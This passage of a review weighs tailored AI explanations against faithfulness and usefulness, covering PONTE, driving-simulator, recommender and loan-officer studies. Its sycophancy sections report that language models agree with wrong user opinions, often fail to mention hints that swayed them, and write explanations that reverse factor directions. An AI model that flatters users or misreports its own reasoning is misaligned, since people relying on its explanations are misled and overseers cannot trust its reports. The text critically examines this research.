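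To see how quickly feedback changes a profile, the researchers had a language model play users with known preferences. PONTE reached the right profile in 94 to 98 per cent of cases, after an average of 1.9 rounds. Three people who played such users needed 2.3 rounds for diabetes and 2.0 for loans. They succeeded in 75 per cent of the diabetes cases and all of the loan cases. The failures came early, when the participants were still getting used to the task.

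These numbers depend on how far the profile had to move. With a step of 0.2, four preferences can move a combined distance of at most 0.4 per round (the square root of 4 × 0.2²). A profile that starts in the middle of every scale therefore needs at least 2.5 rounds per unit of distance. The published ratio for professional users goes as low as 1.9, so some sessions probably started closer to the target. This makes the quick convergence less impressive.

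In a survey, 17 people played patients, clinicians, loan applicants and bank officers, and rated each text as low, medium or high on the four preferences. Their agreement with the intended style, where 1 is perfect, was 0.86 for technicality, 0.78 for verbosity, 0.73 for actionability and 0.69 for depth. Someone who always answered "medium" would score 0.67 if the three levels were equally common, so the result for depth is weak. The survey tested whether people recognised a style, not whether they wanted it. Participants did not judge correctness or completeness, because Vineis and colleagues consider these guaranteed by the checks.

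### Style, selection and substance

A revision can change how an explanation expresses a claim (style), which true claims it includes (selection) or what it claims about the decision (substance).

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Style | "You use 80 per cent of your card limit." | "You use most of your card limit." |
| Selection | "Your missed payments, card use and loan size counted against you." | "Your card use counted against you." |
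| Substance | "Your card use counted against you." | "We refused you because you asked for too much." |

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. This principle helps to show where tailoring becomes misreporting. An explanation that tells Ana she asked for too much misreports the decision, because she will expect the lender to approve a loan of £1,000, and the lender would refuse that too.

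Selecting which reasons to include can also mislead. "With card use of 30 per cent, we would have approved the loan" leaves out the missed payments but still leads to a correct prediction. If Ana were told "Card use was the only problem", she might reduce her card use, miss another payment and be surprised by a second refusal. Even a change of style can mislead, as the gentler wording for heart patients did by weakening the conclusion.

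An explanation can also pass this test but leave out what someone needs to contest the decision, as the second version of Ana's explanation did.

The layout of a text can also change its substance. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores the evidence on a fixed card and plans the order, tone and level of detail separately for each audience. In one case, a draft for a patient listed all the main factors as reasons for the model's stroke prediction, although two of them, hypertension and gender, had pushed the prediction the other way. A reviewing model flagged the error and sent the draft back.

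### Do language models side with the user?

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users even when this makes its answers less accurate. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) added an incorrect user opinion to multiple-choice questions. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), simple statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree in 63.7 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent across seven model families.

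Models do not reliably disclose this influence. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models with wrong hints such as "A user who is usually correct believes the answer is B." The models followed these hints in 45.5 per cent of cases and mentioned them in 43.6 per cent. The second figure is approximate because software counted the mentions by searching for certain words.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models material that revealed a user's views, for instance on politics. The answers matched the user's side about half the time, but each question had two sides, so a model that ignored the material and took a side could match as often. When an answer matched, the model's reasoning often included no decision to tailor it to the user.

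Asking a model afterwards why it gave an answer may not help either. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models without special training almost never acknowledged the hint. When Opus, a stronger model, explained the same answers, it attributed every one to the user's opinion, including those the opinion had not affected. Neither kind of explanation helps identify which answers the user influenced.

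A model's explanation and answer can change together, so checking that they fit each other is not enough. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found that models' reasoning and answers were usually both sycophantic or both not. Their rates of sycophancy differed by an average of only 1.39 percentage points in single exchanges and 0.77 points in longer conversations.

These experiments are about a model's own answers, whereas PONTE's language model reports a decision that the user's opinion cannot change. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers some reassurance here. Models often moved towards a claim in their instructions, whether or not it was the user's belief. But when a source described as reliable contradicted the user, they more often sided with the source.

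A feedback loop can still favour errors that please the user, even if the language model has no tendency to agree with users. Suppose Ana expects the size of the loan to be the reason for the decision and rejects every accurate version. Each new version has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly giving this as the reason. If the checks miss this error, the chance that she sees it at least once in ten versions is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Once she saw it, she would stop asking for changes, and the lender would count her as satisfied.

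### Do people prefer plausible explanations?

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people compared explanations of what a software agent would do next. In interviews, some recognised that an explanation did not match the agent's strategy but liked it at least as much as the alternative. They reasoned that it could be valid for another strategy.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) assigned 25 people to each of five conditions and showed them AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Some saw the reasoning text the model produced before its answer, and others saw a justification a different model wrote afterwards. In 83 per cent of cases, people said the justification helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent for the reasoning text.

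This result is striking because the justification could not be a record of the first model's reasoning. However, the study does not cleanly compare faithful and unfaithful explanations. Palod and colleagues point out that reasoning texts may not reflect a model's actual computations either, and nobody in the study compared the two types directly. People may simply have found the shorter, more orderly text easier to read.

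Users often cannot tell which explanation is faithful. In interviews for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), many participants took the supporting details in ChatGPT's responses as a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Users' approval of an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it is faithful. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) describes a study in which some users dismissed explanations that clashed with their own view of the data. A system that learns from such reactions could begin to avoid explanations that contradict users' views.

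Still, plausibility and faithfulness can improve together. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), language models edited a text to change their own prediction about it. Larger models succeeded more often, and their edits focused more on the evidence people considered relevant. But one type of prompt brought the edits closer to human judgement while making them less faithful, so a designer who measured only the match with human judgement would have chosen that prompt.

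### What checks against the data catch and miss

The usual reply to these worries is that a system can settle the facts first and let users influence only how they are presented. Wen and Lee (2026) apply this approach to fact-checking in *Same Verdict, Different Readers*, where they train a model to rewrite explanations for different readers while preserving the facts. Checks can then catch mistakes in the finished text. In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (2026), a second model rejected an explanation because it placed the most influential feature second, and returned it with a description of the error.

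Such checks work only for the claims they cover. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, employment and education. Each model received the three most important features, their values and whether each had raised or lowered the predicted risk. The table shows the percentage of correct claims.

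| Language model | Value | Direction | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |

GPT-4o mini usually copied values correctly but often reversed their effect. Across all five models, 86 per cent of direction errors presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. For example, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour in one dataset, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. Checking only the number of years would miss this error. No user had expressed an opinion, so the error came from the model's own assumptions rather than from agreeing with a user. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, since the two most expensive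 models here made the fewest.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes an even worse explanation. An applicant had asked to borrow $92,000, a full year's income. A small language model attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a venture, all of which had lowered the risk estimate. It left out the size of the loan, which was by far the largest factor. The researchers had instructed the model not to use numbers, so the explanation gave no figures to compare.

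Pratama and Tseng propose three easy checks, and this text would have failed each of them. An explanation must name only factors supplied to the language model, give the right direction for each, and mention the most important one. The case shows that correct data and strict instructions are not enough to prevent such failures, though a single case cannot show how common they are.

Stricter checks can also interfere with legitimate tailoring. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) treats the order in which a text mentions features as an implied ranking of their importance. If Ana wants to read first about what she can change, a system using this rule would treat the early mention of her card as an error, unless it could recognise that the order isn't meant to indicate importance.

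Some problems can be detected only by comparing many explanations. Van den Bulck and colleagues found one when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the race of people applying to law school. The model told 38 per cent of non-white applicants and 12 per cent of white applicants that race or gender had played no role. These statements were true, but they took up space in a text limited to 250 words. Explanations for non-white applicants covered 14.7 per cent of the less important features, compared with 28 per cent when the researchers withheld race. Designers who give a language model personal details for tailoring should also compare many of its explanations.

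Finally, a text can match its source data even when those data are misleading. Vineis and colleagues assume that the underlying explanation method is reliable. In the credit system Pratama and Tseng studied, two standard methods, SHAP and LIME, had eight of their ten most important features in common but ranked them differently. SHAP ranked past defaults 16th out of 17, because the model relied on a credit grade that already reflected them. An applicant with a default recorded by mistake could therefore receive an explanation that passes every check but never mentions the default.

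## A driving assistant: liked explanations and useful ones

An explanation can match the data and please its reader without helping the reader do anything. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to give people a task and count their mistakes. Silva, Tambwekar and colleagues did this with a driving simulator in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025). They compared the explanations people liked with those that helped them reject bad advice, then developed software meant to account for both.

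### Directions that are sometimes wrong

Participants guided a self-driving car through a simulated city. The car did the steering, but it stopped at every junction for the participant to choose a direction. A small map showed the car and its destination, though not the building sites and crashes that blocked some of the roads. A digital assistant that knew about these obstacles suggested a direction and explained it in one of three formats:

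- **Sentence:** a written reason, for example that a construction project blocks the road to the right.
- **Feature map:** a picture of the view ahead, with the suggested direction in green, the alternatives in red and relevant objects highlighted.
- **Decision tree:** a flowchart of true-or-false checks, with the path to the suggestion highlighted.

About 30 per cent of the time, the assistant suggested the opposite of the best direction. The researchers had taught participants to recognise these cases from the explanations. If an explanation referred to something other than the route and its obstacles, such as the weather, the radio or rush-hour traffic, participants were to do the opposite of what the assistant suggested. In a feature map, the cue was a highlighted sky. After each junction, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they wanted more explanations in that format.

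The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand so that weak explanation software would not disadvantage any format. As a result, the study cannot show whether explanations from real software would expose a real error. The cue also made the task unusually simple, because participants only had to look for a forbidden topic, whereas Ana would have no such cue that her record contains a clerical error.

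Some participants accepted wrong advice even though they had not misread the explanation. They recognised the cue but followed the advice anyway, because the road led towards the destination and they hoped the assistant would be right this time.

### Favourites and best results

In the first study, thirty people completed two practice drives and then nine more, three with each format. They ranked sentences highest, feature maps second and decision trees last. Sentences also worked well for the group as a whole. Participants accepted wrong advice significantly less often with sentences than with feature maps, and they took longest to decide with trees.

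The one advantage of trees was that a smaller share of people's mistakes came directly after another mistake. Silva and colleagues suggest that a tree makes it easier to see why the last decision was wrong. They compare this with the earlier experiment in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, where people preferred written explanations but predicted an AI system's behaviour better with trees.

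The paper does not report how many people preferred a format other than the one they did best with. The closest figures are in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study* (Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, 2023), an early report on 17 participants. Five of the 17 did best with a format other than sentences, and another three did equally well with sentences and another format. About a fifth preferred trees to feature maps, against the general trend. In "several instances", a participant's favourite format was the one they did worst with.

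Some of these mismatches could be due to chance. If each drive had ten junctions, a participant would have seen only about nine wrong suggestions in each format, so one or two mistakes could change which format appeared to work best. In the ranking survey, participants also judged which format was fastest and easiest to use, so the survey measured more than liking.

The full study grouped people by their favourite format and found no significant differences in how well they did with each one. For example, people who favoured feature maps did not do best with them. This is a problem for tailoring, because asking people for their favourite is a poor way to choose a format if the answer does not predict which one will help them. The result does not show, however, that people like explanations that harm their performance.

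### How the software balances the two

The adaptive method keeps two records for each person, one of their yes-or-no answers and one of their right and wrong turns. Silva and colleagues use the same formula to turn each record into a score for every format:

score = −(negatives × total ÷ positives) ÷ number of formats with at least one negative

A softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and scaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a driver has seen each format ten times:

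| | Sentences | Feature maps | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" answers | 9 and 1 | 8 and 2 | 5 and 5 |
| Probability based on preference | 59% | 37% | 3% |
| Right and wrong turns | 8 and 2 | 6 and 4 | 9 and 1 |
| Probability based on performance | 35% | 9% | 56% |

This driver likes sentences best but makes the fewest mistakes with trees. The software mixes the two sets of probabilities:

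probability of showing a format = λ × preference probability + (1 − λ) × performance probability

The weight λ should be high when the driver is likely to turn the right way anyway, and low when a mistake is likely. The software sets it by using a neural network to predict the driver's next turn from the position of the car, the destination and the nearest roadblock. People choose different routes, so the network also has a user embedding, a list of numbers that represents one person. As the driver makes choices, the software adjusts these numbers and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. For instance, the embedding might come to reflect that this driver always heads straight for the destination. It helps predict turns but does not directly record which explanations the driver likes.

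If the network predicts the correct turn with a probability of 0.9, λ is 0.9. The driver then has a 57 per cent chance of seeing a sentence and an 8 per cent chance of seeing a tree. If it predicts a wrong turn with a probability of 0.8, λ is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the chance of a tree rises to 45 per cent.

The published rule gives odd results when the network is unsure. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.40 to a wrong direction, 0.35 to the right one and 0.25 to the third. It predicts a mistake, so λ is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. If it had assigned 0.40 to the right direction instead, λ would have been 0.40. The software thus puts more weight on preference in the riskier case. Setting λ to the probability of the right direction would avoid this.

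The scores also depend on how often the driver has seen each format. A format with four "no" answers out of 40 scores worse than one with a single "no" out of two (4 × 40 ÷ 36 = 4.4, compared with 1 × 2 ÷ 1 = 2, before the division and the minus sign). Yet the driver approved of the first format 90 per cent of the time and the second only half the time. Software that uses this score may therefore move away from a favourite format simply because the driver has seen it often.

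A more basic limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the method requires information about which turn is right. An assistant with that information could simply recommend the turn. A lender usually finds out only months or years later whether a loan was a good decision, so it would need a substitute, such as occasional test cases with known answers.

### Twelve people per comparison

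Some participants in the first study had memorised the correct explanations, so the researchers made the explanations more varied, for example by increasing the number of possible sentences from 6 to 47. They recruited 60 people for a second study. Each person completed a training drive and two calibration drives, then three drives with the balanced method and three with one alternative, in varying order. The table shows which method did significantly better.

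| Alternative | People | "Yes" answers while driving | Rating afterwards | Accepting less wrong advice | Fewer extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random format | 12 | – | Balanced | Balanced | – |
| Preference only | 12 | Preference only | – | Balanced | Balanced |
| Performance only | 24 | – | – | – | – |
| Sentences only | 12 | – | – | – | – |

Explanations tailored only to people's preferences got more "yes" answers, but people accepted more wrong advice and took longer routes. This is the study's best evidence that tailoring explanations to preferences can worsen performance.

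After the drives, participants described how well each method had suited their preferences. Their comments leaned towards the balanced method over preference alone, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.117). The researchers estimate that this comparison needed more than 60 people, but they still discuss the result as if participants had felt better served by the balanced method. If the difference is real, a designer would have to decide whether to follow the preferences people express at each junction or those they express at the end.

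Balancing did no better than using performance alone or giving everybody sentences. Silva and colleagues conclude that in a new setting, their method would match the best format without a preliminary study to find it. However, 12 people are too few to rule out a meaningful disadvantage. The researchers also trained the network on data from their preliminary studies, so a designer who copied the method would need similar data, and could use them to find the best single format.

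The positive results need replication. The paper reports 20 tests of the balanced method against its alternatives, and five had p-values below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about one, so it's unlikely that all five are due to chance. But none would pass a strict correction for the number of tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0025.

### Films and cameras

An older series of experiments, reported in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2012), found a similar conflict when explanations contained what people had said was important to them. The explanations were short descriptions of recommended products. Participants read one, rated from 1 to 7 how much they would like the product, then tried it and rated it again. The smaller the gap between the two ratings, the better the explanation had helped them judge the product. For example,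 if someone gives a film a 7 because it stars a favourite actor, but a 4 after watching it, the gap is 3.

General explanations listed features such as a film's genre and director. Personalised ones used the features each person had rated most important, and for films they also mentioned favourite actors or preferred genres. A third group saw baseline explanations that left out product features and used other information, such as whether a film was on a list of the most popular ones.

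| Experiment | People in all groups | Error, general | Error, personalised | Satisfaction, general | Satisfaction, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, first test | 46 | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.50 | 3.09 |
| Films, second test | 33 | 0.96 | 1.33 | 2.72 | 3.31 |
| Cameras | 47 | 1.14 | 1.88 | 2.38 | 3.27 |
| Short films | 48 | 1.78 | 1.69 | 3.51 | 3.21 |

In the first three experiments, people were more satisfied with personalised explanations but judged the products less accurately with them. The difference in accuracy between general and personalised explanations was significant only for cameras, so Tintarev and Masthoff overstate the result when they conclude that personalisation was in most cases "clearly detrimental" to decisions.

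In the camera study, the general explanations always gave the price, brand and type of camera. Only 8 per cent of the personalised group's choices matched that combination. People may not know which facts will help them predict their own opinion. Tintarev and Masthoff suggest that software could learn which facts help from people's behaviour instead of asking them.

Participants could also say that they had no opinion, and did so for 17 per cent of cameras with general explanations and 2 per cent with personalised ones. The error figures exclude these cases, which could make the general explanations look better than they were. But the missing ratings would have needed an average error of about 5.6, out of a possible 6, to make the two kinds of explanation equal. Personalised explanations seem to have made people confident enough to form an opinion without making that opinion accurate.

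In these three experiments, participants "tried" a product by reading Amazon reviews. In the fourth, participants watched short films, and the pattern disappeared. Personalised explanations were slightly less popular than general ones and slightly more accurate, though neither difference was significant. The comments suggest that satisfaction may have been lower because participants did not know many of the actors and directors, and because the explanations for cartoons named the voice actors.

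The baseline had the lowest error in this experiment, at 1.09, which shows a weakness in the measure. People who saw the baseline often had no opinion or chose a rating in the middle of the scale. A first rating of 4 can be wrong by at most 3 points, whereas a rating of 7 can be wrong by 6, so an uninformative explanation can have a low error because it makes people cautious.

### Explanations that people would rather not see

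A loan officer may avoid an explanation for reasons unrelated to its format. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked people to act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. An AI system had classed one borrower as low risk and another as high risk. Participants could choose whether to see these predictions and an explanation of each, so the study measured revealed preferences. In *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, Chan (2025) had registered a plan to recruit 2,500 people for this part.

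*Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's description of an earlier version of the paper, reports that about 80 per cent of participants chose to see the predictions but only about 45 per cent chose to see the explanations. Some participants received a fixed 50-cent bonus, while others received a dollar if the loan was repaid. Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*, reports that the second group was more likely to look at predictions but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid explanations. The gap in avoidance was about 10 points when the instructions drew attention to fairness. It nearly vanished when arbitrary details, such as whether a borrower's phone number was odd or even, replaced race and gender.

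Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. Officers who learn that the system penalises a borrower for being female or non-white have to choose between fairness and a better chance of a bonus. If they never look, they can follow the recommendation with a clearer conscience. But more than half of the participants skipped the explanation, so most of the avoidance must have had other causes, such as lack of interest.

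This avoidance matters because the explanations changed decisions. When they showed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to switch to treating the borrowers equally. If a lender's software stopped showing explanations because its officers' clicks suggested they preferred predictions alone, it would remove information that had led some of them to reconsider.

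Stated preferences could have a similar effect. In the study by Ahn and colleagues, five people who read about a refused loan dismissed all demographic features as unnecessary or irrelevant to the decision. They may have meant that a lender should not use such features, but software that followed their comments literally could leave the features out of the explanation, which would hide it if the lender had used them.

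In a second experiment, Chan found that people also undervalued explanations when fairness was not at stake. Participants judged a loan that an AI system had labelled high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. They said how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap was the cause. They then learned that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate.

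This information should have made the explanation more valuable. Suppose there is an even chance that the label is due to the gap. If it is, the borrower has an 80 per cent chance of repaying, because the gap is harmless. If the label has another cause, the chance is 30 per cent. Without the explanation, the best guess is repayment, which is right 55 per cent of the time. With it, a participant can predict repayment in the first case and default in the second, and be right 75 per cent of the time. Before learning about the certificate, the same participant would have seen the gap as a bad sign and probably predicted default whether or not the gap caused the label.

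Yet people were willing to pay 25.6 per cent less after they received the information. Those the researcher had guided through the reasoning were willing to pay 23.7 per cent more, which suggests that the others had overlooked how the two facts fit together. A preference survey would have recorded the others' low valuation as a lack of interest in explanations.

### Is it paternalistic to override a preference?

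A designer who gives people the explanation that works best, instead of the one they ask for, could be accused of paternalism, since adults can decide for themselves how much effort to put into an explanation. Someone also has to choose performance as the goal. The driving study counted wrong turns, but a passenger with plenty of time might accept a longer route in return for explanations that are pleasant to read.

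Improving performance cannot be the only goal of an explanation. People might make the most accurate decisions with no explanation at all, but an applicant refused a loan would still be entitled to know why. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reports an experiment with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, in which AI advice with explanations may have led to worse decisions than advice alone.

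However, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) warn in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* that explanations aligned with a person's own criteria can steer that person's decisions, especially when the explanations are plausible but inaccurate. A designer who gives people the explanations they like may therefore influence them as much as one who overrides their preferences.

The objection is strongest when the user alone bears the consequences and understands them. Even then, people usually want an explanation for some purpose. A driver may ask for sentences but also want to arrive quickly, and showing a tree when a mistake is likely serves the second preference. Telling the driver this would be more respectful than quietly giving the "no" button less weight. The assistant could display, "You missed three wrong suggestions with sentences and one with trees. Would you like to switch?"

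The charge hardly applies to Chan's loan officers, because the borrower bears the consequences of their ignorance. Other participants, who could reduce an officer's earnings, imposed penalties 51 per cent higher on officers who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender influenced the prediction. Altiorem's summary mentions remedies including mandatory explanations and access for auditors. Auditor access has the advantage of not relying on the officer to read anything.

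The worry that people will stop using explanations they dislike is harder to dismiss. If 90 per cent of people read a popular format and half of them notice a wrong decision, 45 in 100 catch it. If 80 per cent of readers would notice it with a less popular format, more than 56 per cent of people would have to read that format for it to do better. Tintarev and Masthoff warn that users may leave altogether if an explanation is too poor to help them form any opinion.

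The driving study does not show how large this loss would be. Participants answered "yes" less often with the balanced method than with the one that followed their preferences, though they did not rate it significantly lower afterwards. But they received $20 for a session of 60 to 75 minutes and had to get past an explanation at every junction. A better test would let people switch the explanations off during several weeks of ordinary use and count how many wrong decisions each group catches, including people who have stopped reading the explanations.

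Designers can also avoid part of the conflict by improving the format people already like. Silva and colleagues' software chose between formats but didn't change their content. If drivers prefer sentences but overlook the cue, the sentence could begin with the factor that most influenced the suggestion. The short explanation that Ana likes could include the number of missed payments on her record, and designers could then test whether more applicants notice when that number is wrong.

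## A text classifier: how asking changes the answer

The yes-or-no questions in the driving study may have made people read the explanations more closely. No group drove without the questions, so the study cannot show whether this happened.

Evidence that the way people are asked affects their answers comes from a study of a text classifier, a simpler system that sorts texts into categories such as news topics. In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) described situations involving a text classifier and asked people which explanation they would want in each. One group chose from a list, and another answered in their own words.

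### Two formats, two answers

Suppose a newspaper's classifier files a report on a football club's bankruptcy under "sport", and a reader expected "business". Three types of explanation might look like this:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Factual | "The words 'club', 'league' and 'striker' counted most towards 'sport'." |
| Counterfactual | "Without the word 'league', the classifier would have chosen 'business'." |
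| Mechanistic | "The classifier has learned how often each word appears under each topic, and it adds up the evidence from all the words in an article." |

A factual explanation of this kind is feature importance under another name.

Riveiro and Thill had already tested a theory about which type of explanation suits which situation. People who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened instead of what they expected, so a counterfactual that mentions the expected output should suit a surprising output. *That's (not) the output I expected!* (2021) found support for factual explanations of correct outputs, but not for counterfactual explanations of incorrect ones. So in the 2022 study, they asked people what they wanted.

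When the output matched expectations, most people wanted no explanation, and those who did want one preferred the factual type. Interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for end users, gave similar results. One participant said they might "not even waste my time" on explanations of an expected prediction, though another wanted reasons for a house price so they could defend it to a sceptical buyer.

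When the output was unexpected, people who used the multiple-choice list agreed less about what they wanted, while the free-text answers slightly favoured mechanistic explanations.

The list may be part of the reason. Riveiro's (2024) slides about this research, *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies*, show five answers: factual, counterfactual, hybrid, other information and no explanation. If participants saw these five, anyone who wanted a mechanistic explanation had to choose "other information" or settle for another answer. A person with an empty text box could write, "How does it work?"

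Free text has a different weakness, because someone has to sort the answers into types. A person who writes "Why did it call this sport?" could want to know which words counted, how the classifier works internally or why it did not choose "business". The free-text group also had only 55 people. If 40 per cent of them had asked for a mechanistic explanation, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, so a slight lead for one type of explanation could easily be due to chance.

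### What a different answer can mean

Suppose Ana's lender asks which explanation she would like, and she ticks "what I could change". She may prefer to know how the scoring works, but the form does not offer that option. If so, the format has changed her answer but not her preference.

Alternatively, Ana may have had no preference until she read the options. In that case, her answer is a constructed preference, and she may not still hold it next week.

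The question may also make her read the lender's letter more critically, because she has already thought about what a good explanation should contain. She might then notice that the letter lists one more missed payment than she actually had. This effect, called measurement reactivity, would make the explanation look more effective in a study than it would be for applicants who weren't asked the question.

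A designer can replace a bad list of options with a better one, but even a perfectly worded question can prompt people to form an opinion or read more carefully. Riveiro and Thill conclude that results are sensitive to the details of an experiment. Their comparison of formats cannot show whether the format changed people's preferences or only how they reported them.

### The format changes the report

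Most of the evidence on this effect concerns other kinds of choice. Carlson and Bond (2006) list earlier studies in which people's reported preferences varied with the instructions, the method of asking, the visual background, the social setting and the other options available.

One influence of this kind is asymmetric dominance. People tend to favor an option more when the choices also include one that is clearly worse than it but not clearly worse than its rival. A lender might offer Ana a short counterfactual, a feature list and a longer, vaguer version of that list. Few people would choose the vague version, but it could make the shorter list look better and draw votes away from the counterfactual.

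Another influence is anchoring, in which people's answers move towards a value they have just seen. In research on recommender systems, people's ratings shifted towards the predicted ratings on the screen, even when the researchers had deliberately made the predictions too high or too low. A system that starts each new user with a typical profile, as PONTE does, could have a similar effect on how much detail people say they want. Nobody appears to have tested how either influence affects preferences between explanations.

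Direct evidence shows that the format matters when people help select the content of an explanation. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a classifier in *Selective Explanations* that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Its explanations highlight the ten words that contributed most to the label. People would also consider some of these words important, such as "masterpiece", but others are meaningless, such as "this".

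In the first study, participants read ten reviews and indicated which words mattered for judging the sentiment. One group wrote down the relevant words themselves, while another said whether they agreed with each word the classifier had highlighted. From these answers, software learned to predict which words each person would find relevant. Participants then judged 20 new reviews with the classifier's help, and the explanations showed the irrelevant words in grey.

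People who wrote down words named 11.1 different words on average, while people who responded to highlighted words approved 51.9. The writing group's ten most common words were all favourable, such as "amazing" and "enjoyable". The other group's top ten also included "annoying", "waste" and "worst".

This difference affected the explanations. For the writing group, the words that the software most often treated as irrelevant included "best" and "like". The classifier wrongly called one favourable review negative, partly because of words such as "this" and "to". In Lai and colleagues' examples, the software greyed out these words for a participant who responded to highlighted words, but left them prominent for one who wrote words down. Participants in the writing group were more likely to accept the wrong label for this review.

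The writers probably found it easier to think of favourable words, or stopped once they had written a few, so their answers are weak evidence that they cared only about praise. Agreement with a highlighted word is also an imperfect measure of preference, because the highlighting suggests an answer. People tended to reject words that contradicted the review's overall sentiment. For instance, someone might reject a highlighted "boring" in a positive review even though the word is clearly relevant. Lai and colleagues considered the rejections too unreliable to use and trained the software on randomly chosen unselected words instead.

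### Answering can form a preference

*Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) contrasts economists' traditional assumption that people already have preferences with the view that people construct them in response to the task and its context. According to the paper, most researchers take a middle position in which people construct preferences when they are new to something. Hoeffler and Ariely studied which kinds of experience make preferences more stable.

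In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson write that memories define what people like and how they choose, aside from a few preferences that evolution has hardwired. This would leave Ana with little to draw on when she answers the lender's question, since she has never compared explanations of a refusal. A fraud analyst who reads 50 explanations a day has much more.

However, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three studies in which people sometimes had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. One example explanation might therefore do little to help Ana judge whether she would want more like it.

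People who lack a firm preference can still give consistent answers. *Preference Change Through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) discusses experiments on how much people would pay to avoid pain. Someone might offer 20p in one part of an experiment and 40p for the same pain a few minutes later. One interpretation is that people have almost no idea how to price pain, but try to make each answer fit the ones before it.

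The same could happen in a series of questions about explanations. If Ana happens to choose the shorter explanation in the first pair, she may keep choosing short ones to be consistent, and the software would record a strong preference for brevity. In an adaptive method like the one for Sudoku, path dependence could add to the effect. The workers who judged video summaries by the displayed percentage may also have formed their criterion during the task.

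Findings differ on how long constructed preferences last. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* cites one study in which they lasted for years and another in which they faded within minutes. The second is by Simon et al. (2008), who also question whether stability would be desirable, since a preference formed for one decision would then constrain many later ones. Ana might choose a counterfactual because she wants a loan now, and still receive counterfactuals years later, when she needs to check a record for errors.

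A stable answer does not prove that the preference existed before anyone asked, because people can form a preference while answering and then keep it. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) argues that stable preferences are compatible with theories of preference construction.

These works are about consumer choices and experiences such as pain. No experiment seems to show whether asking people a few questions can give them lasting preferences about explanations of automated decisions.

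### Answering can change later judgements

Researchers can test whether measuring something changes it by measuring some people and not others. In *Combining Experiences Over Time*, Ariely did something like this with pain. He examined whether rating pain continuously while it lasts affects the overall rating people give afterwards.

Research on explanations rarely includes such a comparison. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants recorded a first choice before they saw the AI system's suggestion, and then paid more attention to the explanation when the suggestion surprised them. The researchers believe the same pattern would occur if participants didn't record a choice, but acknowledge that this step forces people to make one. Someone who has committed to "negative" is more likely to be surprised by "positive" than someone who is still undecided.

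A related finding is that jargon can make a poor scientific explanation seem better than it is, but people rate such explanations lower once they have answered follow-up questions or tried to explain the subject themselves. Asking people to write down which words matter in a review might have the same effect, because it makes them work out their own reasons. A tick-box question about preferred length probably would not have this effect.

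Lai and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of being asked for input. They divided the 118 participants in their first study among the two input methods and a control group that saw the original explanations and answered no preliminary questions. None of the 161 participants in the second study provided input. Some saw explanations with words greyed out according to the majority opinion of the first study's participants, and others saw the original explanations. The table shows how each kind of selective explanation compared with the originals.

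| Measure | Own input (first study) | Other people's input (second study) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | Higher | Higher |
| Perceived usefulness | Higher | No significant difference |
| Workload | Higher | No significant difference |
| Time spent on the task | Shorter, but not significantly (p = 0.06) | No significant difference (p = 0.76) |

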